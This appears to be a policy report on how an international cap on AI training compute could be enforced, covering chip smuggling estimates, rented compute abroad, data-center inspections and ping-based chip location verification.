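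The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance, because both depend on guesses about what reporters and investigators missed. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and investigators found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It acknowledges that the evidence cannot settle where in that range the true share lies. The published estimates are also not independent of each other, because Epoch AI's dealer model draws heavily on CNAS's, and an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure.

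| Estimate | Period | Low | Median | High | Low estimate could train in 100 days | Median could train in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 13,000 | 103,000 | 599,000 | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1.3 million | 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

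(Stocks are in H100-equivalents, with Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS count. Training figures assume 40 percent utilisation.)

Even the lowest of these estimates implies enough chips to break a cap of 10^25 FLOP four times over, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate implies enough to reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest cap anyone has proposed. No single actor has all these chips, however, and most probably went to companies that wanted a few hundred or a few thousand each. Orders of that size could still threaten a strict cap. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is about enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

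Court cases provide firmer numbers. In one, prosecutors reached a plea deal over a company called Hao Global, and Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from the case as having probably reached China. Those chips could do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. In the largest case so far, the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and accused them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that hardware to China. If the $510 million of servers were typical of the rest, they amounted to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

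According to the Supermicro indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use the quantities it was buying. Anyone who compared its purchases with its floor space or electricity supply could have seen the mismatch. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the company, but Epoch AI notes a long gap between that hold and the public charges.

Investigators have been slower still with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia later catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has proved in court where they went, and Megaspeed said it complies with the rules. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American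 AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and requested records from Nvidia in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. A 100-day training run that began when the investigation opened would have finished before the department requested those records.

Even then, government agencies could not agree on a response. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

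Nvidia's earlier claim, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "there is no evidence of chip diversion" is no longer tenable. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called diversion "indisputable", though it added that the exact volume remains unknown. Nvidia has since said that it will make some foreign cloud providers use its tracking software. It is more defensible to argue that smuggling is small beside total sales, since Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. That might reassure someone who wants to slow China's progress as a whole, but the enforcer of a cap has to worry about the absolute number of smuggled chips.

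Other evidence suggests the true figures could be higher. C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found diverted chips in six months of public records and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the total. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most of the world's advanced chips. If the allegations are true, the deception worked on the firm with the most complete production records in the industry. CSIS also cites an estimate that over a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips reached China through gray markets. That estimate may include legal sales, since China openly bought almost $18 billion of one such chip before the United States restricted it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI.

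A cap might be easier to enforce than export controls if China joined the agreement and meant to keep it. Chinese tax, customs and company records would then become available too, whereas the Chinese government had no wish to find the chips smuggled in despite export controls. On the other hand, smugglers who sell chips have to advertise, and much of Epoch AI's evidence comes from reporters who answered the advertisements. Somebody assembling a hidden stock for a single forbidden training run would have no reason to advertise.

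### Rented computing abroad

An actor who cannot buy chips can rent them in another country. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, trained AI models there on rented Nvidia servers and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware adds that the client had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, and that the Malaysian company asked it to register locally to avoid scrutiny. Once the client registered there, a simple identity check would have found a Malaysian customer.

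For years, Chinese companies could mostly rent chips located abroad legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a quarter would be at least 500,000. A count of chips inside China would miss all of these.

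BIS changed its position with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is an official measure of chip speed, and The Vanguard USA puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

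Under the rule, BIS also expects a supplier to keep evidence of the data center's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data center will not provide it, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A cap could similarly require suppliers to refuse sales to any data center that could not identify its large customers.

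The threshold is too high to enforce the strictest caps, though. In 100 days, 750 H100s could do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a Chinese company could stay within the rule and still break a cap of 10^24. Reaching 10^25 at one site would take it more than a year, but renting 700 H100s from each of four providers would cut that to about 100 days. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share work, but four unrelated operators might each be serving part of one run without knowing it.

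The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed Congress to give it this power. Congress has not passed the bill, so a cap that relied on the same authority could be challenged in court.

### Whose records are credible

Declarations are most credible from a publicly traded domestic developer. Its auditors, chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity company all keep records that it does not control, and its executives could go to prison for falsifying its accounts. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would need about 290,000 H100s and 290 megawatts, which no such company could keep out of its books. But a company with that many chips could do a run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time on about 290 of them, and record the work as something else. Paper records would probably not reveal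 this, so enforcing the cap would depend on an employee reporting it. The company would also gain much less from such a small run, so a moderate chance of being reported may be enough to deter it.

A cloud customer's declarations are about as useful as the provider's checks on them. A large American provider would gain little and risk a great deal by helping one customer break the law. A small provider abroad may depend on a few big customers and so have a strong reason to accept their paperwork, as the Malaysian company apparently did. Until providers pool their records, a customer that divides its work among several of them can expect to exceed a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 operations undetected.

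Enforcers can monitor a state or group outside an agreement only through its sellers' records, much as the United States has had to do with China. If a quarter of diversions are detected, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, a penalty must be more than three times the gain to deter a buyer. Even that multiple is too low, because Epoch AI's rate includes cases that investigators discovered long after the chips had arrived.

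A rival state that joins an agreement intending to cheat would make the least credible declarations. It can alter customs entries, order utilities to misreport and jail anyone who talks to foreigners. Other governments could still compare its declaration with the sales records of foreign chip companies. On Epoch AI's median estimate, those records would have missed about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. They would also miss every chip the state made in its own factories, since no foreign seller, shipper or customs service has a record of those chips.

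## Enforcing a cap by inspecting data centers

An inspector inside a data center can count its chips, including any that a state made for itself, and, with enough access, find out what they are running. Inspection can therefore reveal breaches that don't show up in records, but only if whoever controls the building lets the inspector in or a government can force them to.

### Physical access in place of special chips

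Supporters of an early cap argue that governments need not wait for chips that can report on themselves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that physical access can often replace remote checks that are not yet technically possible. Without any new hardware, inspectors can visit a data center to confirm where its chips are and read the owner's code to see what the chips are running. Chips that reported their own location and workload would save inspectors the visit and keep the code private.

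There is a strong case that inspectors can count and locate chips. Scher and Thiergart rate chip registers and physical counts as highly feasible within a year, and according to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work, governments could begin in-person inspections almost immediately.

Inspection is weaker for checking what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they review still need years of development. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 2001, but shared by all the major powers. They want safeguards that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long, even for a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

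### Finding, counting and gathering the chips

Under Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country has 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and move it into a facility declared to the agreement's inspectorate. The country must also submit a register of the chips' types, numbers, locations, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner cannot account for a missing chip by saying it was scrapped.

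Owners would keep their property. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would usually stay where it is and accept cameras and guards. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to a monitored building, and their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments could make this easier by buying chips outright, subsidising electricity in the monitored buildings, or paying a reduced price for broken chips that somebody might otherwise repair and hide.

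Scher and colleagues want all the chips located because an inspector cannot check a chip without knowing where it is. Current chips are also too easy to tamper with for anyone to rely on remote controls, and an owner could decline to install the software. Scher and colleagues consider gathering the chips in known places the only feasible option short of destroying them. This would also make it easier for other countries to disable the chips if a government abandoned the agreement.

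An appendix to the draft sets out the order of work, starting with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Smallest such cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in | Largest such cluster could reach it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
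| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

(Training times use the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation.)

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its group could complete a forbidden run, so a larger one could finish long before inspectors arrived. Owners must report all their clusters on the first day, so this gap helps only those who lie, but they are the owners inspectors most need to reach. Article V of the treaty sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters, while under the appendix the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years.

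Once the chips are in place, inspectors have to make sure they stay there. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding the exits jointly, pointing cameras at the chips, and checking a random sample of serial numbers on repeat visits. Tamper-evident seals would show whether anyone had opened a rack. The equipment is ordinary, and nuclear inspectors already use more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

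### Checking what the chips do

Under Article VII of the draft, inspectors would stay at every declared facility and check how its operator uses the chips. If they could not tell whether the chips were doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stay off. This could enforce a cap at any known site from the first day, because chips can't train a model while they are off. But switching off a large data center would also stop its lawful services, and few governments would accept that for long. The other methods try to let lawful work continue.

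| Method | What inspectors need | Feasibility (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | A log of all chip use, and ways to confirm it | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of work | Code, data and weights, in a data center both sides trust | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Control of the network equipment | High | Under 1 year |
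| Power and network signatures | Sight of the code at the start and after major changes | High | Under 2 years |

In **compute accounting**, the operator logs every job. Inspectors confirm as many jobs as they can, then add up the chip-hours that remain unexplained. The site passes if those chip-hours are too few for a training run above the cap.

The lower the cap, the more of a data center's chip-hours inspectors have to account for. A site with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 700,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation, or 0.65 percent. To rule out a run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the site's chip-hours. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP they would need about 94 percent, and for 10^26 a little over a third. The site could not reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days even if it did nothing else. A developer can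 also split a run among several sites, so unexplained hours at different sites have to be counted together.

Even honest logs may be too imprecise for enforcing a cap. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who accepted that much overhead without question would let the operator hide a third of the site's work, about fifty times the margin for a cap of 10^24.

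Re-running a logged job tests whether it happened. The operator provides the code, the data, the random numbers it used and copies of the weights saved during the job. A second data center repeats randomly chosen short stretches of the job and compares the results.

Repeating a sample of the logged work takes little computing. Suppose the operator of the 50,000-chip site logs its work in blocks of 1,000 chip-hours, and 0.65 percent of the blocks are false because the chips were training a forbidden model. Repeating 460 random blocks would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one false block. About 210 H100s could do that in the same 90 days. An operator could instead add a little hidden work to many true jobs, and the repeated results would then match. Inspectors could compare how long each job took at the site and when repeated, but the operator could blame any difference on inefficient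 software.

Finding a place to re-run the work is difficult. The operator must send its code and weights to a building where it is confident nobody can copy them, and Scher and Thiergart think a government might guard such code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Under an earlier version of the agreement, in Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the work would have been re-run at a facility of a new international agency. The later draft does not specify a place.

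**Limits on network traffic** avoid this problem because inspectors never see the code. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. Running a finished model takes a few dozen to a few hundred closely linked chips, and the text going in and out uses very little network capacity. An operator could therefore divide a data center into pods of 128 chips, with fast connections within each pod and only slow ones between pods. Inspectors would use cameras and visits to confirm that nobody had added cables between pods.

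Suppose the limit is 100 megabits per second for each pod, about the speed of a home internet connection. A pod that writes 100,000 word fragments a second needs about 3 megabits per second. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections every few seconds. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send once at that limit.

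Scher and Thiergart think this method may be among the most effective if governments need one soon. It would make some lawful work impractical, such as running models that produce video, and would be less effective against training methods that exchange compressed corrections at long intervals. A single pod could also train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilisation, 128 H100s would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, but 128 Rubins would need only 13 days in 8-bit. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore require much smaller pods, perhaps too small to run the largest models. The method suits higher caps much better, since the same pod of Rubins would need about three and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

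The pods may still be needed for chips designed mainly for inference, which some companies now sell. MIRI expects such chips to be inefficient at pre-training but warns that a determined state might use them for it anyway.

**Power measurements** alone may not distinguish training from inference. The two draw power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cheat could make training look like inference by running it about 20 percent slower, a slowdown a state could easily tolerate. They propose that an inspector first create a signature of an approved job by reading its code while meters record its power use and network traffic. Afterwards the inspector watches only the meters, and asks to see the code again if the readings drift or the operator changes the software. Operators therefore have a good reason to stay close to the recorded pattern. The inspector still has to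 be sure that the code shown to them was the code running on the chips.

An interim cap would probably have to combine these methods. Traffic limits could rule out large runs across most of a data center, and inspectors could then concentrate accounting and re-running on the chips that need fast connections for approved training.

### Inspectors, sites and months

A rough staffing estimate helps show whether this is practical. Suppose the countries in an agreement have 6.4 million H100-equivalents, about a third of Epoch AI's count of chips worldwide. Of these, 5 million are in 100 large data centers, 900,000 in 300 smaller ones, and 500,000 in 5,000 clusters that must move. This split is hypothetical.

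Inspectors would only have to check a random sample of chips. If they check the serial numbers of 1 percent of all registered chips, they have a 95 percent chance of noticing when 290 are missing, wherever in the system those chips came from. That many H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days of 16-bit training. At a site with 50,000 chips, the sample would be 500. If each pair of inspectors takes ten minutes to find a chip, read its serial number and see it respond, a team of four can finish in a week.

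The other assumptions are these:

- A team of four spends a second week at each large site installing cameras and seals. A smaller site takes one week in all.
- Two inspectors need half a week to supervise the move of one cluster.
- Afterwards, each large site has two inspectors on duty around the clock, one for each side, which takes about ten people. Each smaller site has two resident inspectors, the number that American regulators place at each commercial nuclear power plant.

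| | Sites | Inspector-weeks per site | Inspectors needed to finish in 120 days | Permanent inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | 100 | 8 | 47 | 1,000 |
| Smaller data centers | 300 | 4 | 71 | 600 |
| Clusters to move | 5,000 | 1 | 294 | 0 |
| Total | 5,400 | | about 410 | 1,600 |

The permanent staff would have to arrive before the counting teams, because a site with 50,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. If recruiting, vetting and training take six months, the first full inventory would be complete about ten months after the decision to go ahead. Governments could shorten this delay by training inspectors before the agreement takes effect, as the draft's appendix recommends. At $300,000 a year each, 1,600 inspectors would cost $480 million a year, about 0.25 percent of the chips' purchase price.

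The result depends most on the number of small clusters, which nobody knows. With 20,000 of them instead of 5,000, the first phase would need about 1,300 inspectors. Newer chips would also make sampling much harder. Seventeen Rubins can reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training, and inspectors would have to check one chip in six to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 17 are missing. At a site with 50,000 Rubins, that would take the same team about four months. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, 1,700 Rubins would have to go missing to exceed the cap in the same time, and a sample of 1 percent would be more than enough to detect this.

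### What the Oxford researchers would build first

Harack, Trager and colleagues think that states could not verify rules about data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner (*Verification for International AI Governance*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025).

Part of the difference comes from what each group requires of a verification system. The Oxford report assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that training methods improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover the secret AI work of armies and intelligence agencies. That last requirement rules out having inspectors read code, because no intelligence agency would allow it. MIRI's researchers want a cap sooner and accept more intrusion to get one. The two groups overlap, since Scher is one of the Oxford report's many co-authors,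 so the points on which they agree have less independent support than the number of publications suggests.

The Oxford design uses cryptographic commitments, which are short codes computed from files. A commitment reveals nothing about the file, but anyone who sees the file later can confirm that it is the same one. While a data center works, trusted hardware produces commitments to its programs and data. The operator later supplies the real files to a neutral data center, which checks them against the commitments, tests whether the work complied with the rules, and releases only the verdict.

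The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data sealed while a program runs and lets outsiders confirm which program it was. Older chips lack this feature. The alternative is to fit the network equipment with devices that make commitments to all the traffic passing through it. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install such devices within months, but acknowledge that nobody knows the cost or the time needed at full scale.

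States would have to build the neutral data center together, and neither side could be allowed to read what it processes. They would also need agreed ways to inspect the hardware, constant monitoring for tampering, and protection against the best state hackers. No one can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have reason to distrust a neutral data center full of Nvidia chips, and the United States would have reason to distrust one full of Huawei chips.

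Other experts disagree widely about whether such hardware can work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board also doubts that confidential computing would withstand every state's attacks. Some specialists consider the five-year target realistic, but a government setting an interim cap should not assume that the system will be ready by then.

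The design also allows a delay between the work and the check, which states may want because old secrets are less sensitive. Under a compute cap, even a few weeks' delay could mean that inspectors learn of a forbidden model only after its owner has copied it.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Governments and companies will object that inspectors could be spies. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and these inspectors would see the code and data. They would work under supervision, a log would record what they opened, and they could not take storage devices out of the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest using neutral inspectors who live at the site and have little contact with their home countries.

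These rules make it harder to copy files, but they cannot stop an expert from remembering a clever training method. That would matter less under the draft than it does now, because runs of that size could use only techniques on an approved list. Under a cap without such a list, companies would have much stronger grounds to keep inspectors away from their code.

Military and intelligence sites are harder to inspect. Article VII would allow lighter and more automated checks there, and the drafters admit that this unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. The article would also put the weakest checks where a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden run.

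Harack and colleagues offer a more inventive answer that they call speculative. Both sides would inspect a set of chips in a joint facility and seal it inside a shipping container. The owner could then take the container to a secret location, and a constant data link would show that nobody had opened it and that the chips were following the rules. A rival might still find the container by setting off a small earth tremor or an electromagnetic pulse and noting when its sensors reacted. Repairing a failed chip would mean bringing the container back for another inspection. Their more practical advice is to keep AI data centers away from other sensitive sites, so that inspectors see less of those sites.

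### Sites that nobody declares

Even perfect inspection of declared sites gives no information about undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80 percent of a country's hardware, and they leave politicians to decide whether the other 20 percent matters. For a compute cap, it clearly does. Twenty percent of the world's AI chips is about 4 million. If each were equal to an H100, they could do 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is 14 times the loosest cap anyone has proposed.

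Scher and Thiergart reply that inspectors should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. The draft agreement would stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, which would cut off most new supply to a secret site. It would do nothing about chips hidden before the agreement began.

For undeclared sites, the draft's appendix rates each search method by the size of cluster it could find. When governments check on one another, satellites are very useful down to 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. For clusters of 16, the only methods it rates as very useful are mandatory reporting by owners, sales records, watching the black market and whistleblowers. Visits to suspicious buildings are only somewhat useful at that size, because too many buildings could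 hold such a cluster. A government searching its own territory can also question technicians and run sting operations against dealers, so undeclared sites are mainly a problem between rival states.

The draft lets a country request a challenge inspection of a building it suspects on another country's territory. Article III leaves approval to an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and makes its proactive decisions by consensus. If that rule applies to challenge inspections, either country could block one on its own soil. The refusal would be suspicious, but the other government would have to decide how to respond without any inspection findings.

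### Evaluators inside AI companies

A government can order access to data centers in its own country and punish refusal, and some companies have already offered a form of access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Both pledges are voluntary, so either company could withdraw its own.

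Whether such evaluators could help enforce a cap depends on what they are allowed to see. An evaluator who only tests finished models would learn very little about the compute used to train them. One who could read the records of which jobs ran on which chips could do compute accounting every day, and would have a fair chance of noticing a forbidden run on 290 H100s that the company had logged as something else. Secrecy would be a smaller obstacle than it is between rival states, because a company can sue an evaluator who leaks its code. A law that set a cap could require this access from every developer with enough chips to exceed it, without waiting for new hardware or a treaty.

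## Checking remotely where chips are

After inspectors count a site's chips, they cannot tell whether the chips have been moved unless they leave cameras or return. If chips responded to signals over the internet, enforcers could check their locations every day from another country. Many chips now in use could do this after a software change, so location checking is the only hardware-enabled function that an interim cap could plausibly use soon.

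### Timing a signal

A chip could report its own position from satellite navigation, as a phone does, but its owner could easily falsify the report. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200. Satellite signals are also weak inside data centers. Phone masts and Wi-Fi routers could serve as reference points instead, but attackers can manipulate them too, and the chip would usually need an added antenna.

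IAPS favours timing a signal instead. The method, called ping-based location verification, has four steps:

1. A landmark server, whose own position the enforcer knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key, a matching code that can confirm signatures but cannot produce them.
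4. The server multiplies half the delay by the speed of light. The chip cannot be further away than the result.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled out and back, so the chip is at most 5 milliseconds away. Light in a vacuum covers 1,500 kilometres in that time, and nothing travels faster, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary glass fibre, so if the signal went through fibre, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres.

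| Round trip | Furthest the chip can be (vacuum) | Furthest the chip can be (fibre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

The chip is usually much closer than either figure, because cables take detours, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each millisecond of such delay adds 150 kilometres to the vacuum limit.

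An owner who wants to mislead the server can delay the chip's reply. This widens the circle around the server, but the chip is still inside it. The owner cannot make a distant chip look close, because its signal would have to travel faster than light. A late reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because the network may have been slow. With several landmark servers, the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

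Location is easy to check in Malaysia, where many diverted chips were first shipped. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Singapore is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor should easily meet that limit. Northern Vietnam is harder because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a local server in about a millisecond to show it was not in China.

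A limit based on ordinary internet delays would be easier for honest owners to meet, but IAPS warns that smugglers could beat it by leasing unused fibre, known as dark fibre. Suppose that normal traffic between Singapore and Hainan takes 50 milliseconds and the enforcer accepts any reply within 40. A smuggler in Hainan could use dark fibre to reply in little more than 20 milliseconds. The smuggler could not beat the 13-millisecond limit, because it depends only on the speed of light.

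IAPS expects delay-based methods to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres. It considers them good enough to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country and thinks chip designers should probably add that check as soon as possible. Locating a chip anywhere in the world, without knowing where it is supposed to be, still involves several unsolved problems.

### The private key

The timing shows only that something nearby answered, so the check relies on the signature to identify the chip. A smuggler might leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. Without the chip's private key, the computer would have to forward each random number to China and wait for the signed reply, which would take too long. With a copy of the key, it could sign immediately, and the landmark server could not detect the substitution.

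This makes the key the method's weak point. A smuggler has to copy it without ruining the chip. If copying took separate laboratory work for each chip, hiding the 290 H100s that can reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days might be practical, but hiding the 29,000 needed to reach 10^26 in the same time would be much harder. But a flaw that let owners read keys through software could expose the keys of every chip of that design at once.

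IAPS thinks moderately advanced attackers could manipulate delay-based checks, but that a central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for most actors other than states. A register does not help if the manufacturer keeps copies of the chips' keys. A state that makes its own chips could order the manufacturer to keep copies, and other members of an agreement would then have little reason to believe the chips' replies.

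### Two estimates of the cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to the same institute an estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Since $1 million would pay for ten such servers for four years, the lower estimate is probably for a small network that only rules out a few countries as a chip's location.

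Both figures are tiny compared with the price of the chips. Even $12.5 million a year is about 60 cents for each of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. But landmark servers are only part of a working system, which also needs people to record where each chip is supposed to be, persuade its owner to connect it and investigate when it doesn't respond.

CSET concluded in September 2026 that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It compared methods by how accurate and secure they were, how often the check could be repeated, and whether outsiders could verify the result. It rated pings and physical inspections above other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips. CSET considers pings more cost-effective than inspections and better able to keep up as the number of chips grows.

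Under the staffing assumptions used earlier for inspections, a pair of inspectors who need ten minutes per chip would take about four working years to check all 50,000 chips at one large site, while a server could ping them all in minutes. The permanent inspectors in that example would cost about 40 times as much each year as the highest estimate for landmark servers. This comparison overstates the advantage of pings, because those inspectors would also check what the chips are doing. CSET recommends using pings to produce leads and inspectors to follow them up.

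CSET also warns that location verification has shortcomings that reduce its value and have received too little attention. CSET proposes letting companies choose their own methods during a trial period before BIS, the export-control agency, decides whether to require a particular one. Throughout, a single body would track where each chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise the last owner, who may be the smuggler, would be responsible for reporting it missing. An independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers, since a chip company that ran them would be checking up on its own customers.

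### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Companies already use location tracking on a modest scale. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google tracked its own AI chips across its data centers for security. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that it presented in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), the customer installs a small program on each server that sends readings such as power use, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud service, and the customer sees a map of its chips. Nvidia publishes the program's code so that customers can audit it.

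Before Nvidia released its location software, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that it would estimate a chip's position partly from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional for most of 2026. In early November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

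On 30 November Nvidia announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, so that export officials can audit which chips they have and where, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the rule covers only "some" overseas providers that specialise in AI, and adds that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say when the rule takes effect or exactly how audits will check location.

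Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 of its chips, which is about one in 200 of the AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The owners of these chips agreed to the software, so they are probably among the least likely to be hiding anything.

The reports disagree about how much Nvidia can see. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that the company could notice its chips in places where they are not allowed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. If an audit depends on customers opening their records, a government will learn little about providers that do not cooperate.

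### Which chips a software update could cover

Checking a chip's identity remotely requires attestation, a signed statement from the chip about itself. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on newer chips, according to *RPM Installation*, NVIDIA's instructions for installing the agent.

| Chips | Runs Fleet Intelligence | Prospects for signed location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes | Attestation already available |
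| Nvidia Hopper, including the H100 | Yes, without attestation | Probably possible with a firmware update |
| Nvidia Ampere, including the A100 | Not listed as supported | Nvidia was exploring support in December 2025 |
| Nvidia gaming cards | No | Outside the software's scope |

The gap for Hopper chips matters because, by October 2025, Nvidia had shipped more Hopper chips than chips of the next generation. An H100's owner installs the agent with full administrator rights over the server. Without a signature from the chip, a dishonest owner could probably alter the agent and send false readings.

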